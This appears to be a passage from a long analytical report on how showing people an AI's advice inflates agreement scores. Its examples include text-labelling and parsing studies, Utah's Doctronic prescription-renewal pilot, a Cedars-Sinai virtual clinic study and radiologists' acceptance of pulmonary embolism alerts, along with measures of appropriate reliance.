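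Accuracy can also appear to rise with agreement because the answer key is biased towards the AI's answers. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) asked 51 Hungarian high-school students to judge whether 50 knee X-rays showed osteoarthritis. The students recorded a first decision, saw the AI's verdict, and gave a final answer. The AI was trained on labels from a public repository, and the first answer key came from the same repository.

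Judged by the repository's labels, seeing the AI's answers led students to correct 184 wrong answers and change 59 right answers to wrong ones, a gain of 4.9 points. The researchers then had a radiologist and two trainees relabel the images without seeing the original labels or the AI's answers. This panel found 23 of the 50 images too ambiguous to label. On the other 27, seeing the AI's answers led students to correct 61 answers and get 40 wrong that they had first got right, a gain of only 1.5 points. Most of the original gain had come from the ambiguous images, where following the AI moved students towards the repository's answer.

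The panel's grades are also an imperfect measure of the truth, because its members often disagreed before they conferred. Relabelling didn't cause most of the difference, since the gain on the 27 clearer images was already down to 2.5 points by the repository's own labels. Still, the study shows how an AI can get credit for improving people's judgement when part of what it did was teach them the conventions of its training data.

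### Measuring the inflation in labelling tasks

Researchers who label text have measured the inflation more directly than hospitals have, because they can easily give the same texts to people with and without suggestions. Schroeder and colleagues did this with 410 annotators and over 7,000 annotations. Their main dataset was 200 quotes from recorded group conversations in New York about Covid-19 and vaccination. For each quote, five people chose from 20 labels, such as "Family & Friends" for someone whose relatives had influenced their health decisions. A label counted if at least three people chose it.

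One group worked without suggestions. Three others saw labels from GPT-4, each in a different form:

- a line of text below the quote listing "Suggested tags"
- the same line, but stating that the tags came from AI
- an interface with the suggested labels already highlighted

Without suggestions, the annotators' majority choices included 40% of GPT-4's labels. With suggestions, they included between 81% and 87%, depending on the form of the suggestions. Highlighting had its clearest effect on unanimity, as all five annotators chose 8% of GPT-4's labels without suggestions and 38% when the interface highlighted them.

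The researchers then did what many developers do and used the human labels to grade the model. Their measure was the F1 score, which combines two proportions. Precision is the share of the model's labels that also appear in the answer key, and recall is the share of the answer key's labels that the model found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a model applies a label to ten quotes, the answer key applies it to eight, and six quotes are in both sets, precision is 0.60, recall is 0.75 and F1 is about 0.67.

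GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against labels from people who had worked alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions as plain text, a gain of 0.32. Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, went from 0.44 to 0.79 when people had seen its own suggestions, a gain of 0.35. Each model's output stayed the same, so both gains came from the change in labels.

The scores for individual labels show the compression that the formula predicts for raw agreement. Against the unaided labels, GPT-4 scored 0.81 for spotting talk of a post-pandemic future and 0.20 for spotting health education by community organisations. Against the assisted labels, it scored 0.81 and 0.76. A developer who saw only the assisted scores would have little reason to suspect that the model and the annotators understood "health education" differently. These are extreme cases, and each label appeared in at most 15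 quotes in the unaided set, but the scores rose for 19 of the 20 labels.

The suggestions also changed what annotators found in the conversations. Unaided annotators found four quotes in which people said they had based their vaccine decision on data, while annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions found 19. A health department using the assisted labels might conclude that data had persuaded far more people than the unaided labels suggest.

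People's decisions were less independent when they saw suggestions, and they also took longer. People averaged 54 seconds per quote without suggestions and between 66 and 91 seconds with them, though some of the extra time may have been spent answering an additional question about how helpful the suggestions were.

### Do experts resist?

Schroeder and colleagues recruited online crowdworkers for a subjective task, and they acknowledge that specialists might be harder to sway. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) tested four experts in international policy, who assigned topics to each paragraph of long interviews about AI policy in India. Each expert labelled one interview alone and a different one with GPT-4's labels visible. Together, they labelled each of the four interviews once with GPT-4's labels and once without.

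The average kappa between expert and model was 43.9% without suggestions and 71.5% with them. It rose for all four interviews, by 9 to 48 points. Comparing each expert's two interviews gives a wider range of increases, from less than 3 points to 55.

Each condition had only one expert per interview, so some of these differences must reflect the people and the texts. The researchers report an extremely small p-value, but they calculated it by treating 176 paragraphs as independent, even though only four people made all the decisions. The direction of the effect is convincing, but its size is much less certain.

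The experts also worked more than twice as fast with suggestions, at 225 words a minute compared with 96. Perhaps they used the model's labels in place of some of their own reading of an hour-long interview, while crowdworkers reading a short quote had little to skip. If so, relying on the model's labels both saved the experts time and made their decisions less independent.

An earlier stage of the study suggests what the experts might have missed. Two of them listed 27 topics without GPT-4's help. The other two saw a list of 22 from GPT-4 and ended up with 12, mostly by merging or deleting its topics. The final list, which all four met to agree on, included five topics entirely absent from GPT-4's list, such as policing and surveillance. An agreement score based only on GPT-4's list could not have counted those omissions.

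The formula for assisted agreement uses raw shares of matching decisions, so neither study's figures can be put into it. Kappa subtracts chance agreement, and F1 ignores every case where both the model and the answer key leave a label off. Substituting a kappa of 43.9% for *a* would give a meaningless switch rate.

*Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) found only a small effect from showing people a model's labels. Two annotators checked the model's emotion and sentiment labels on 40 short texts and agreed with them 70% to 80% of the time. When they worked without seeing the labels, agreement fell slightly and the work took about 50% longer. The sample is too small to rule out a sizeable effect, but it would be wrong to assume that every assisted score is inflated as much as GPT-4's was.

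A 2026 study with a newer model and more experts also found that experts mostly kept their own ratings after seeing an AI's. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 people with teaching experience rated 12 educational videos on ten aspects, each on a scale from 1 to 5. They first rated the videos alone, then saw scores and reasons from an AI judge built on Google's Gemini 3 Flash and could revise their ratings. They changed only 17% of ratings where the AI's score was sound and 21% where the researchers had planted a wrong one.

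These percentages include ratings that already matched the AI's, so they aren't switch rates. Still, they suggest much less switching than in the earlier labelling experiments. The difference could be because the experts had already committed to a rating, because they had instructions to verify the AI's output and not copy it, or because of their expertise.

### When the inflated labels become a test

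Contaminated labels can do wider damage than a contaminated agreement score, because researchers reuse them as answer keys to test other systems. Language researchers have created labels by correcting a machine's output since at least the Penn Treebank, a large collection of grammatically annotated English. Its creators reported in 1993 that correcting automatic annotations was faster than starting from scratch and gave more consistent results.

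Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, tested how this affects the resulting scores. They used two parsers, Turbo and RBG, which are programs that work out the grammatical structure of a sentence. Five trained annotators produced three answer keys for the same 360 sentences. For one key, a person annotated each sentence from scratch and another reviewed the result. For each of the other two, a person corrected one parser's output.

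The score is the share of words for which the parser finds both the word it depends on and the relation between them:

| Answer key | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| Made by people from scratch | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Made by correcting Turbo | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| Made by correcting RBG | 84.4% | 87.9% |

The two parsers tie on the human answer key, but each wins on the key made by correcting its own output, so a researcher could choose the winner by choosing which parser's output to correct. Each parser also scores higher on the key made from the other's output than on the human key, because the two share some tendencies that people don't. An answer key made with one AI's help may therefore also inflate the scores of similar AIs.

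This score is a raw share of matches, so the formula does apply. For Turbo, disagreement fell from 17.7% of words to 10.8%, a switch rate of 39% if there were no reversals. The equivalent rate for RBG was 32%. The effect occurred even though the annotators had months of experience and the form required them to actively approve each word.

On the whole, the parsers caused more mistakes than they corrected, so the higher scores don't simply reflect parsers catching people's errors. Berzak and colleagues tested this by asking an annotator who hadn't worked on a sentence to rank the competing answers without knowing where they came from. These judges preferred the answer from the human key in 57% to 64% of disagreements. Where a reviewer had approved an answer peculiar to one parser, they preferred the human one in 74% to 85% of cases. Models do sometimes catch people's mistakes, though. *WhoSaidIt*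 reports that a language model correctly labelled several examples that annotators had overlooked, including an Italian speaker's remark that a dish didn't look vegetarian.

A decade later, the teaching-video study found a similar reversal with modern models. It used two versions of an AI judge, one built on Gemini and one on a GPT model. The two were almost equally accurate when compared with the average ratings experts gave before seeing any AI output. The Gemini version was off by an average of 0.85 points and the GPT version by 0.87.

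For the study's main answer key, a researcher instead settled each rating after reading the experts' scores, their discussion and the Gemini version's commentary. The Gemini and GPT versions had tied against the other key, but against this one the Gemini version's average error fell to 0.55 and the GPT version's rose to 1.00.

Some of that gap may be genuine. In one video, the narrator places DNA replication in the wrong phase of cell division. The Gemini version caught this and all 12 experts missed it, so an answer key made without its commentary would have been wrong. But the adjudicator had no commentary from the GPT version, so any mistakes that only the GPT version found could not improve its score. Dong and colleagues treat the comparison with the AI-free ratings as the primary one for this reason.

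The choice of answer key also affected how much the AI appeared to help the experts. After they saw its output, their average error fell by 0.14 points against the adjudicated key, but by only 0.05 to 0.10 against keys based on the original ratings. Collecting independent judgements first, as this study did, protects an evaluation only if those judgements are still used as the answer key.

Major public evaluations have also used labels that people made with AI help. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs an annual competition for search systems, in which professional assessors judge whether each retrieved passage answers a query. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) reports that in 2024 the assessors judged some topics by hand and others by editing labels from GPT-4o. For a third group of topics,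 GPT-4o removed the passages it labelled irrelevant, and the assessors judged the rest without seeing its labels.

That third group allows a rough check on the assessors' independence. They rejected about 28% of the remaining passages as irrelevant when they couldn't see GPT-4o's grades, and about 24% when they could. The difference is small and the topics weren't the same, so the result is consistent with professional assessors holding to their own standards. Yet the human editing brought little visible benefit, since system rankings based on the edited labels matched the fully manual rankings no better than those based on GPT-4o's labels alone. In both assisted conditions, the assessors also couldn't restore relevant passages that GPT-4o had already discarded.

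## What do agreement figures from medical deployments show?

The labelling studies could compare people who saw the advice with people who didn't, but medical deployments rarely allow that comparison. Readers therefore have to work out who saw the advice and what the scorers counted as agreement before they can interpret a published agreement figure from a clinic.

### Utah's prescription-renewal pilot

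In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which an AI system from the startup Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. A patient proves her identity, photographs her pill bottle, and answers the AI's questions about side effects, other medicines and changes in her health. The AI either recommends a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the case to a doctor. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

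The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), signed in October 2025, reduces human oversight in three phases. For the first 250 patients, licensed physicians review every renewal decision before the prescription goes to a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every decision after the prescription has gone to the pharmacy. After that, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The agreement lists "physician concordance rate" as a benchmark in all three phases but doesn't set a rate Doctronic must reach.

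The signed agreement counts the first 250 patients across all drugs. The state later changed this, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Each group of medications now becomes eligible for the second phase separately, after 250 filled prescriptions in that group, and the office still has to approve the move. Under the old rule, Doctronic could have ended advance checks on blood thinners largely because of its record with allergy tablets. The new rule addresses this, but it doesn't make the reviewers more independent.

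The agreement does not require physicians to make their own decision before they see the AI's. Their task is to review the AI's decision, so the concordance rate measures how often they agree with it after seeing it.

The physicians also rely on the AI for most of their facts. If it doesn't ask a patient about fainting, the reviewer may never learn that she has fainted, and may agree with the AI on a renewal that a doctor with the full history would have refused. Under the terms of the agreement, reviewers are supposed to assess how well the AI took the history, but they can't assess answers to questions it never asked.

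A memo from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) describes a similar gap in the records. A renewal may be based on a dispensing record, which shows the drugs a patient has collected but not her laboratory results, blood pressure or doctors' notes. The memo says the list of eligible drugs leaves out those that need routine laboratory monitoring, but it also proposes requiring laboratory results for several drugs on the list, including two blood thinners and a diuretic.

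The memo points out that many ordinary renewals are based on equally little information. That is a fair argument for allowing the service, but it doesn't make the concordance rate more informative. A laboratory result that neither the AI nor the reviewer has can't cause a disagreement unless the reviewer notices it's missing.

### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published results from the pilot's first five months. Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the AI's recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first reviewer agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the reviewer wanted more information, such as laboratory results, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

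The AI escalated the remaining 28% of cases. Physicians agreed with 69% of those escalations and called the other 31% overly cautious. Combining renewals and escalations gives the overall agreement at first review:

(0.72 × 0.91) + (0.28 × 0.69) = 0.85

The physicians therefore agreed with the AI in about 85% of all cases. Cohen's kappa is about 0.61, assuming that physicians who called an escalation overly cautious would have renewed the prescription.

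The reviewers rejected 31% of the AI's escalations, so they clearly weren't approving whatever it did. But rejecting an escalation and accepting a renewal both favour giving the patient the drug, so physicians who assumed that most renewals are fine could produce these figures without examining any of them closely. The 31% is good evidence that reviewers will overrule the AI when it's too cautious, but much weaker evidence that they will catch a renewal it should have refused. Wrongly renewing a prescription is the more dangerous mistake once prescriptions go out before anyone checks them.

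The published results also can't show how often the reviewers would have objected if they had decided before seeing the AI's recommendations. They objected to 9% of the recommended renewals. If seeing the recommendations led them to drop half of the objections they would otherwise have raised, they would have objected to 18% on their own, and if it led them to drop none, they would still have objected to 9%.

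Doctronic may also use the reviewers' verdicts to change the system. Adam Oskowitz, one of its founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals where physicians found it overly cautious. The state, in a data sheet that TechTarget quotes, welcomes overcaution in a new system and says it isn't rushing to reduce it. If Doctronic does retune the AI, the 91% figure will apply only to an earlier version, and the new one may recommend renewals in the cases where a second opinion matters most.

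### How 91% became 97%

When the first physician asked for more information, a second reviewed the case. The first approved 91% of the recommended renewals, and at least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate in 97%. The second must therefore have agreed with the AI in about two-thirds of the cases that the first had questioned.

Fierce Healthcare attributes this to expected disagreement between reviewers, which is reasonable because doctors differ over when to order another blood test. But if they differ enough to explain this, a second physician would probably have objected to some of the renewals the first approved. The published results don't describe a second review of those cases.

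Re-examining only the disagreements, which statisticians call discrepant analysis, is the procedure that the FDA's guidance advises against, because it can only raise the score. Suppose the first physician approves 91 of 100 renewals and questions nine. The second physician approves six of those nine. Now suppose the second physician also examines the other 91, without knowing the first physician's verdict, and objects to nine of them. The agreement score depends on the counting rule:

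| What counts as agreement with the AI | Renewals out of 100 |
|---|---|
| The first physician approves | 91 |
| Either physician approves | 97 |
| The second physician approves | 88 |
| Both physicians approve | 82 |

The second physician in this example is only slightly stricter than the first, objecting to 12 renewals instead of nine. Yet agreement could range from 82% to 97% depending on the counting rule, and only the highest figure uses the rule behind Utah's 97%. A score that counts approval by any one physician would also tend to rise with each extra reviewer. If two physicians each approved 91% of renewals independently, at least one of them would approve more than 99%.

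The state also has the disagreements graded for risk. In an update about three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* says that Doctronic had analysed them using a published risk scale, and the reported cases ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". The grades help in judging how serious the known disagreements are, although the company was grading its own product. Grading only the disagreements can't reveal a harmful renewal that the reviewer also approved.

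### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) sent a letter, signed by 11 of its 14 members, asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It argued that every refill needs a fresh assessment, in which a clinician adjusts doses, looks for side effects and new drug interactions, and checks that the medicine still works.

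The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day. It replied that a licensed physician was reviewing every refill decision, so the pilot was "already operating safely at the standard of care". The AI would have to prove consistently safe before the second phase could begin. The department also invited the board to examine "AI-to-physician concordance rates" when evaluating the system.

The state's reply is a reasonable defence of the first phase, when a physician can still stop a bad renewal. But the state also uses this review to measure the AI. The physician should see anything that might help her protect the patient, which could include the AI's recommendation and reasoning, but if her decision is also used to measure the AI, she should make it before seeing them. The review can therefore protect patients well and still measure the AI poorly, which becomes a problem when the state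 uses that measurement to decide whether patients still need the review.

The board's objection affects what the agreement figure means, although the board doesn't discuss how to calculate agreement in its letter. If a proper refill requires a fresh assessment, a physician who reads the AI's summary and clicks "approve" hasn't done the task that the AI is supposed to match.

The state could answer that many doctors don't make a fresh assessment either. Its memo describes clinics where a covering clinician works through a queue of refill requests with limited review of each one. Matching those clinicians might show that the AI is no worse than current practice, which matters to patients who would otherwise go without their medicine, but it wouldn't show that the renewals are safe. Even showing that the AI is no worse would require comparing it with decisions that clinicians made without its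 advice, which the pilot's concordance rate doesn't do.

### Newer thresholds and later results

Utah has since set numerical thresholds for other pilots. Legion Health, whose AI renews psychiatric medications, must exceed 98% agreement over its first 250 requests and 99% over the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. That allows at most four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second.

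An AI can meet these thresholds, like any pass mark for assisted agreement, partly by being persuasive. Suppose physicians would agree with it on 90% of requests unaided. It would pass the 98% threshold if seeing its advice led them to switch to its answer on slightly more than 80% of the remaining requests, and never led them to abandon an answer that already matched.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy initially requires two independent physicians to approve every prescription in pilots where an AI diagnoses and treats a few conditions, such as mild acne. A company can apply for lighter review only after sustained agreement of at least 95%, and only if the AI has missed no condition that should have made it stop.

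Requiring both physicians to approve is stricter than counting approval by either one, as Doctronic's 97% does. It also protects patients better. But if both physicians see the same AI recommendation, their judgments aren't independent of it.

By July, Doctronic expected to move soon to fully automated refills, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). On 22 October, the Utah public radio station KUER published figures that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project had obtained, and Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) summarises them. Patients made 2,317 refill requests from January through September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. The company has publicly cited 97% agreement with human doctors and no adverse events. In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both physicians disagreed with the AI over safety concerns.

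The AI therefore completed at most 26% of requests, although it had recommended renewal in 72% of cases during the first five months. Both figures could be correct, because some patients may have failed the identity check or given up before the AI reached a decision. They would count as requests but not as reviewed cases. Still, an agreement rate among reviewed renewals is weak evidence about the much larger number of people who requested one.

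If the 13 cases are the entire 3% that neither physician approved, the company's 97% figure is based on roughly 370 to 520 renewals. The medical details of those cases are probably more useful to a regulator than the percentage. Two physicians saw something wrong with each case, and investigators can check whether the AI missed a warning sign or never had the relevant information.

The state is now reviewing Doctronic's figures with the help of ten volunteer clinicians. Using reviewers from outside the company removes one source of bias, but they will produce an unaided agreement rate only if they decide each case before learning what the AI and the earlier physicians decided.

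### The 99.2% that came before the pilot

When Doctronic applied to Utah, it had a more impressive figure from a company study, in which the AI's treatment plan aligned with the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Doctronic's AI for prescription renewals gets OK from Utah, stirs some debate* (2026) reports that the result impressed the state's commerce department.

The figure comes from *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor*, a paper whose co-authors include both of Doctronic's founders. It compared the AI with board-certified clinicians on 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. According to the company's proposal to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the AI's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81% of cases.

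The two therefore named different conditions in about 95 visits, yet their treatment plans aligned in at least about 90 of them. That can easily happen in urgent care, where rest, fluids and a follow-up appointment suit many minor illnesses. Treatment alignment was thus a fairly easy test, because an AI could do well on it while often being wrong about what the patient had.

The proposal doesn't state whether the clinicians saw the AI's assessment before making their own. They may have, because people using Doctronic's ordinary service can chat with the AI and then book a video visit with a physician. If they did, the 99.2% is an assisted score rather than a measure of unaided agreement. Either way, the criterion for agreement was loose.

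Experts also reviewed the visits where the diagnoses differed and judged the AI better in 36.1% of them. The proposal cites this in the AI's favour but doesn't report how often the experts judged the clinician better. It also doesn't mention any expert review of the visits where the diagnoses matched, so this comparison also misses errors that the AI and the clinician shared.

Whatever the clinicians saw, the study tested a different task from renewing prescriptions. Working out why someone has a sore throat isn't much like deciding whether a patient with high blood pressure should stay on the same drug for another 90 days. The 99.2% agreement may have justified a pilot, but it couldn't establish that the AI renews prescriptions safely.

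### Cedars-Sinai Connect

An agreement figure can also understate the quality of an AI's advice. *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) examined 461 visits to Cedars-Sinai Connect, a virtual clinic that uses AI from K Health. The AI's initial recommendations matched the physician's final decisions in 262 visits (56.8%).

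Patients at the clinic first answer about 25 questions from the AI. It combines their answers with their medical records and suggests a diagnosis, prescriptions, laboratory tests and referrals. A physician then sees the patient by video and makes the decisions.

The physicians had to scroll down to see the AI's recommendations, and nobody knows how often they did, so it's unclear whether the advice raised the 56.8% agreement. If no physician scrolled down, all of that agreement was unaided. But if they all did, and the advice changed their minds in 20% of the visits where they would otherwise have disagreed, unaided agreement would have been 46%.

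The study's definition of agreement was also much stricter than Doctronic's. The AI and the physician had to match on all of these:

- the diagnosis group, such as viral respiratory conditions
- the medication, including its type and dose
- the types of laboratory test
- non-urgent referrals
- urgent referrals

A physician who accepted everything except one throat culture counted as disagreeing. If the physician and the AI matched on each item 90% of the time, independently of the others, they would match on all five only 59% of the time. The 56.8% is compatible with close agreement on most individual decisions, so ranking it against Doctronic's 91% or 99.2% would be a mistake.

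The choice of visits probably worked in the AI's favour. The researchers included only types of symptom for which earlier work had found the AI accurate. They also left out 133 visits in which the AI had withheld its recommendations because its confidence was too low. This is a sensible way to test the advice physicians would receive, but the result doesn't measure how well the AI would do across all patients who contact the clinic.

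Unlike Utah's second reviewers, the study's expert physicians examined cases of agreement as well as disagreement. They rated all 199 visits where the AI and the physician differed and a random 85 of the 262 where the two agreed. The researchers gave each sampled agreement more weight so the results represented all 461 visits.

The experts rated the AI's recommendations as better in 20.8% of visits and the physician's decisions as better in 11.3%. In the other 67.9%, they gave both the same rating. They rated the AI's recommendations as optimal in 77.1% of visits and the physicians' decisions as optimal in 67.1%.

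In about 5% of visits, the experts rated both the AI and the physician as inadequate or potentially harmful. Some of those visits may have been disagreements in which the two made different mistakes, but reviewing only the disagreements would have missed the rest.

As in the Singapore mammography study, many of the disagreements weren't the AI's fault. The researchers looked more closely at 111 disagreements in which the two decisions were rated differently and at least one was rated inadequate or potentially harmful. The AI had the better rating in 71 and the physician in 40. Physicians had sometimes prescribed antibiotics for viral infections or failed to order a urine test. The AI had sometimes sent people to the emergency department unnecessarily or missed something the physician could see on video.

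Three features of the study weaken the evidence for the AI's lead. The experts knew which recommendations came from the AI because those appeared in a different format, and this could have made them more generous to the AI or harder on it. K Health funded the study, and its employees took part in the rating. The experts also worked from transcripts, so they may not have given full credit to a physician who changed a diagnosis after looking at a patient's eye.

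The rating scale may also have favored the AI. Care had to follow clinical guidelines to be rated "optimal", and K Health had built guideline-based rules into its system. Following guidelines is often good medicine, and the experts did allow for a patient's circumstances. But a physician who had a sound reason to depart from the guidelines, and didn't mention it during the call, could have received a lower rating.

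The experts' final ratings agreed well, with an average kappa of 0.756, but some of that agreement may come from discussion. In 114 of the 199 disagreements, the first two experts differed so much that a third joined them to discuss the case, and the kappa uses the ratings they gave afterwards.

The AI's lead also varied by symptom. Urinary symptoms accounted for about a fifth of visits but roughly two-thirds of the AI's net advantage. The AI was better in 40.8% of urinary visits and worse in 9.2%, compared with 15.9% and 11.7% of respiratory visits, which made up most of the sample. Its lead would therefore probably be smaller than the overall result in a clinic that mostly treats coughs.

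The AI's influence may contaminate even this comparison of quality. When a physician adopts the AI's recommendation in full, their decisions match and will usually get the same rating, whether the advice was good or bad. Zeltzer and colleagues call their findings a conservative estimate of how much the AI could improve care, because physicians may not have used its advice. That's plausible if the advice would mostly have helped them. But some physicians may have followed bad advice when they would have done better alone, and those cases would look like ties. The study is evidence that these experts usually preferred the AI when it and the physician seriously differed, but it can't show how the AI compares with physicians who never had access to it.

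### Pulmonary embolism scans

Agreement can also change over time, and a rise doesn't necessarily reflect growing trust in a good product. In a 2026 study of 117,063 scans for pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs) and 389 radiologists, the share of the AI's positive findings that radiologists rejected fell from 30% to 12%.

Agreement with the AI's alerts rose from 70% to 88%. Like any override rate, this figure is based on decisions by people who had seen the AI's advice, and it leaves out any clots the AI missed.

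One explanation is that the radiologists learned to accept sound alerts. At first they may have dismissed them because they didn't trust the software or hadn't yet seen how often it found small clots they had overlooked. Another is that they became more deferential and checked alerts less carefully. Or they may have judged every alert correctly throughout, while the AI improved or more of the patients had clots.

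These invented figures for 100 alerts show how each explanation could produce the same fall:

| Explanation | Alerts that are real clots | Rejected before | Rejected after | Radiologists' correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists learned | 88 | 12 false alarms and 18 real clots | 12 false alarms | 82, then 100 |
| Radiologists deferred more | 70 | 30 false alarms | 12 false alarms | 100, then 82 |
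| Alerts became more accurate | 70, then 88 | 30 false alarms | 12 false alarms | 100, then 100 |

The agreement rate is the same whether the radiologists learned, so that 18 patients whose clots they would have dismissed now get a correct diagnosis, or deferred more, so that 18 patients without a clot now get a wrong one and may take blood thinners they don't need. Including more scans in the study would not change this.

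Learning and deference can also happen together. A radiologist who finds that the AI's alerts are usually right has good reason to trust them more, and may then spend less time looking for the exceptions. As her agreement with the AI rises, her accuracy could improve at first because she stops dismissing real clots, then decline because she starts accepting false alarms.

To tell what happened, a hospital would need to know whether its radiologists were still rejecting false alarms. It could ask experts who hadn't seen the AI's output to read a random sample of the flagged scans from before and after the fall. The sample would have to include alerts the radiologists accepted, because any false alarms they no longer caught would be among them.

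## Does agreement with visible advice still tell us anything?

The best case for counting agreement with visible advice is that advice sometimes corrects people's mistakes. Radiologists who accept more of an AI's alerts than they used to may have learned that the alerts are good. Or suppose a doctor is about to renew a blood pressure drug when the software alerts her that the patient's last two potassium results were high. She looks them up and refuses the renewal. Her decision now matches the software's, but she made it for a good reason, which would also have convinced her if a colleague had raised it. An evaluator who discards her decision because she saw the advice also discards evidence of the most useful thing the software did.

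Checking an answer can also be easier than producing it. A radiologist might scroll past a tiny aneurysm in several hundred images, but recognise it at once when the software circles it. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes drafted by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. It adds that omissions may be particularly hard to catch, since the reviewer has to notice something that isn't there.

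People also have to check the advice. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a survey of healthcare professionals who use generative AI, respondents verified an average of 70% of the text it drafted, although most had seen it make clinically relevant errors. The survey can't show whether they skipped the passages that rarely go wrong or had become complacent.

Agreement with unaided people may also be a worse measure of an AI's accuracy than agreement with people who saw its advice. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* describes a study in which AI models and human abstractors extracted quality measures from hospital records. In nearly half of the discrepancies, the AI was right and the human was wrong. Suppose an AI and unaided abstractors disagree on 10% of records, the abstractors are wrong in half of those, and the two are never both wrong on the same record.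 Unaided agreement is 90%. If the abstractors saw the AI's answers, corrected all their own mistakes and changed nothing else, agreement would rise to 95%, the AI's true accuracy.

A hospital that only wants to know whether staff accept a tool should still use assisted agreement, but acceptance isn't a sign of benefit. In an experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants who more readily accepted biased AI advice made more errors and tended to rate the advice as more helpful.

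### One agreement rate, three accuracies

The abstractors' score improved because they switched only when the AI was right. To see how much depends on this, split the switch rate in two. One part is how often people adopt the AI's answer when it is right and they would have been wrong. The other is how often they adopt it when it is wrong and they would have been right. On a yes-or-no question with no reversals:

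accuracy with advice = unaided accuracy + (share of cases where only the AI is right × switch rate toward right advice) − (share of cases where only the person is right × switch rate toward wrong advice)

In the earlier example, the doctor and the AI are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, so only the doctor is right in 16% of cases and only the AI is right in another 16%.

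| Switch rate toward right advice | Switch rate toward wrong advice | Assisted agreement | Doctor's accuracy | How often the AI is right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | 87.2% | 86.4% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 87.2% | 80.0% | 84% |
| 40% | 80% | 87.2% | 73.6% | 81% |

The hospital logs 87.2% agreement whether the advice improved its doctors' decisions, made no net difference or made them worse.

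The last column shows how strongly a match still suggests that the AI is right. When the doctor decides without seeing the advice, a match is strong evidence, because the AI is right in 94% of the cases where they agree, compared with 80% of cases overall. When she sees the advice first, a match is weaker evidence if she is good at telling right advice from wrong, and almost no evidence if wrong advice sways her more than right advice does.

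The value of overrides changes even more. If the doctor adopts right advice 80% of the time and wrong advice 40% of the time, the AI is wrong in three-quarters of the remaining disagreements, so investigating them is a good way to find its mistakes. If those rates are reversed, the AI is right in three-quarters of them.

If the AI is better than the doctors, they can benefit from its advice even if they can't tell when it is right. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time and a doctor 70%, again with independent errors. If she switches to the AI's answer in 60% of disagreements, regardless of who is right, her accuracy rises from 70% to 82%, and agreement rises from 66% to 86.4%. If the accuracies are reversed, agreement rises by just as much, but her accuracy falls from 90% to 78%. Deferring this way is a good policy only if she already knows that the AI is better, which the agreement score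 was supposed to help establish.

### Measuring whether people can tell good advice from bad

Researchers who study how people work with AI use the term appropriate reliance for following the AI when it is right and not when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure it. They credit the two most specific measures to Schemmer and colleagues, who proposed them in 2023:

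- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which a person switches to the AI's answer, among those where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which a person keeps their own answer, among those where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong.

Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's advice when it is right, and relative self-reliance is how often they don't switch when it is wrong. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) treats them as a pair, which makes sense because someone who always follows the AI scores 100% on relative AI reliance and 0% on relative self-reliance. Anyone who follows advice at a fixed rate, whether or not it is right, gets two scores that add up to 100%. A higher total suggests that people can tell right advice from wrong. The endoscopists in the Barrett's oesophagus trial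 scored 36% and 71%, a total of only 107%.

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) reports these measures alongside the agreement rate and the overall switch rate. Raees and Papangelis say those two rates can't show whether reliance was appropriate. But even the newer measures leave out every case where the person and the AI agreed from the start, so they miss errors that the two shared. They also require a first answer from the person and a reference standard for every case. A hospital with both can calculate the AI's accuracy directly, without the assisted score. The newer measures are still useful for showing how well its staff use the AI.

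The evidence that people can tell good advice from bad is fairly weak. Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices, so the results may not apply to doctors. Explanations didn't protect clinicians from wrong advice in the experiments on breathing failure and mammograms, and *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) found that explanations had rarely produced appropriate reliance in other studies. Later experiments have mostly had similar results.

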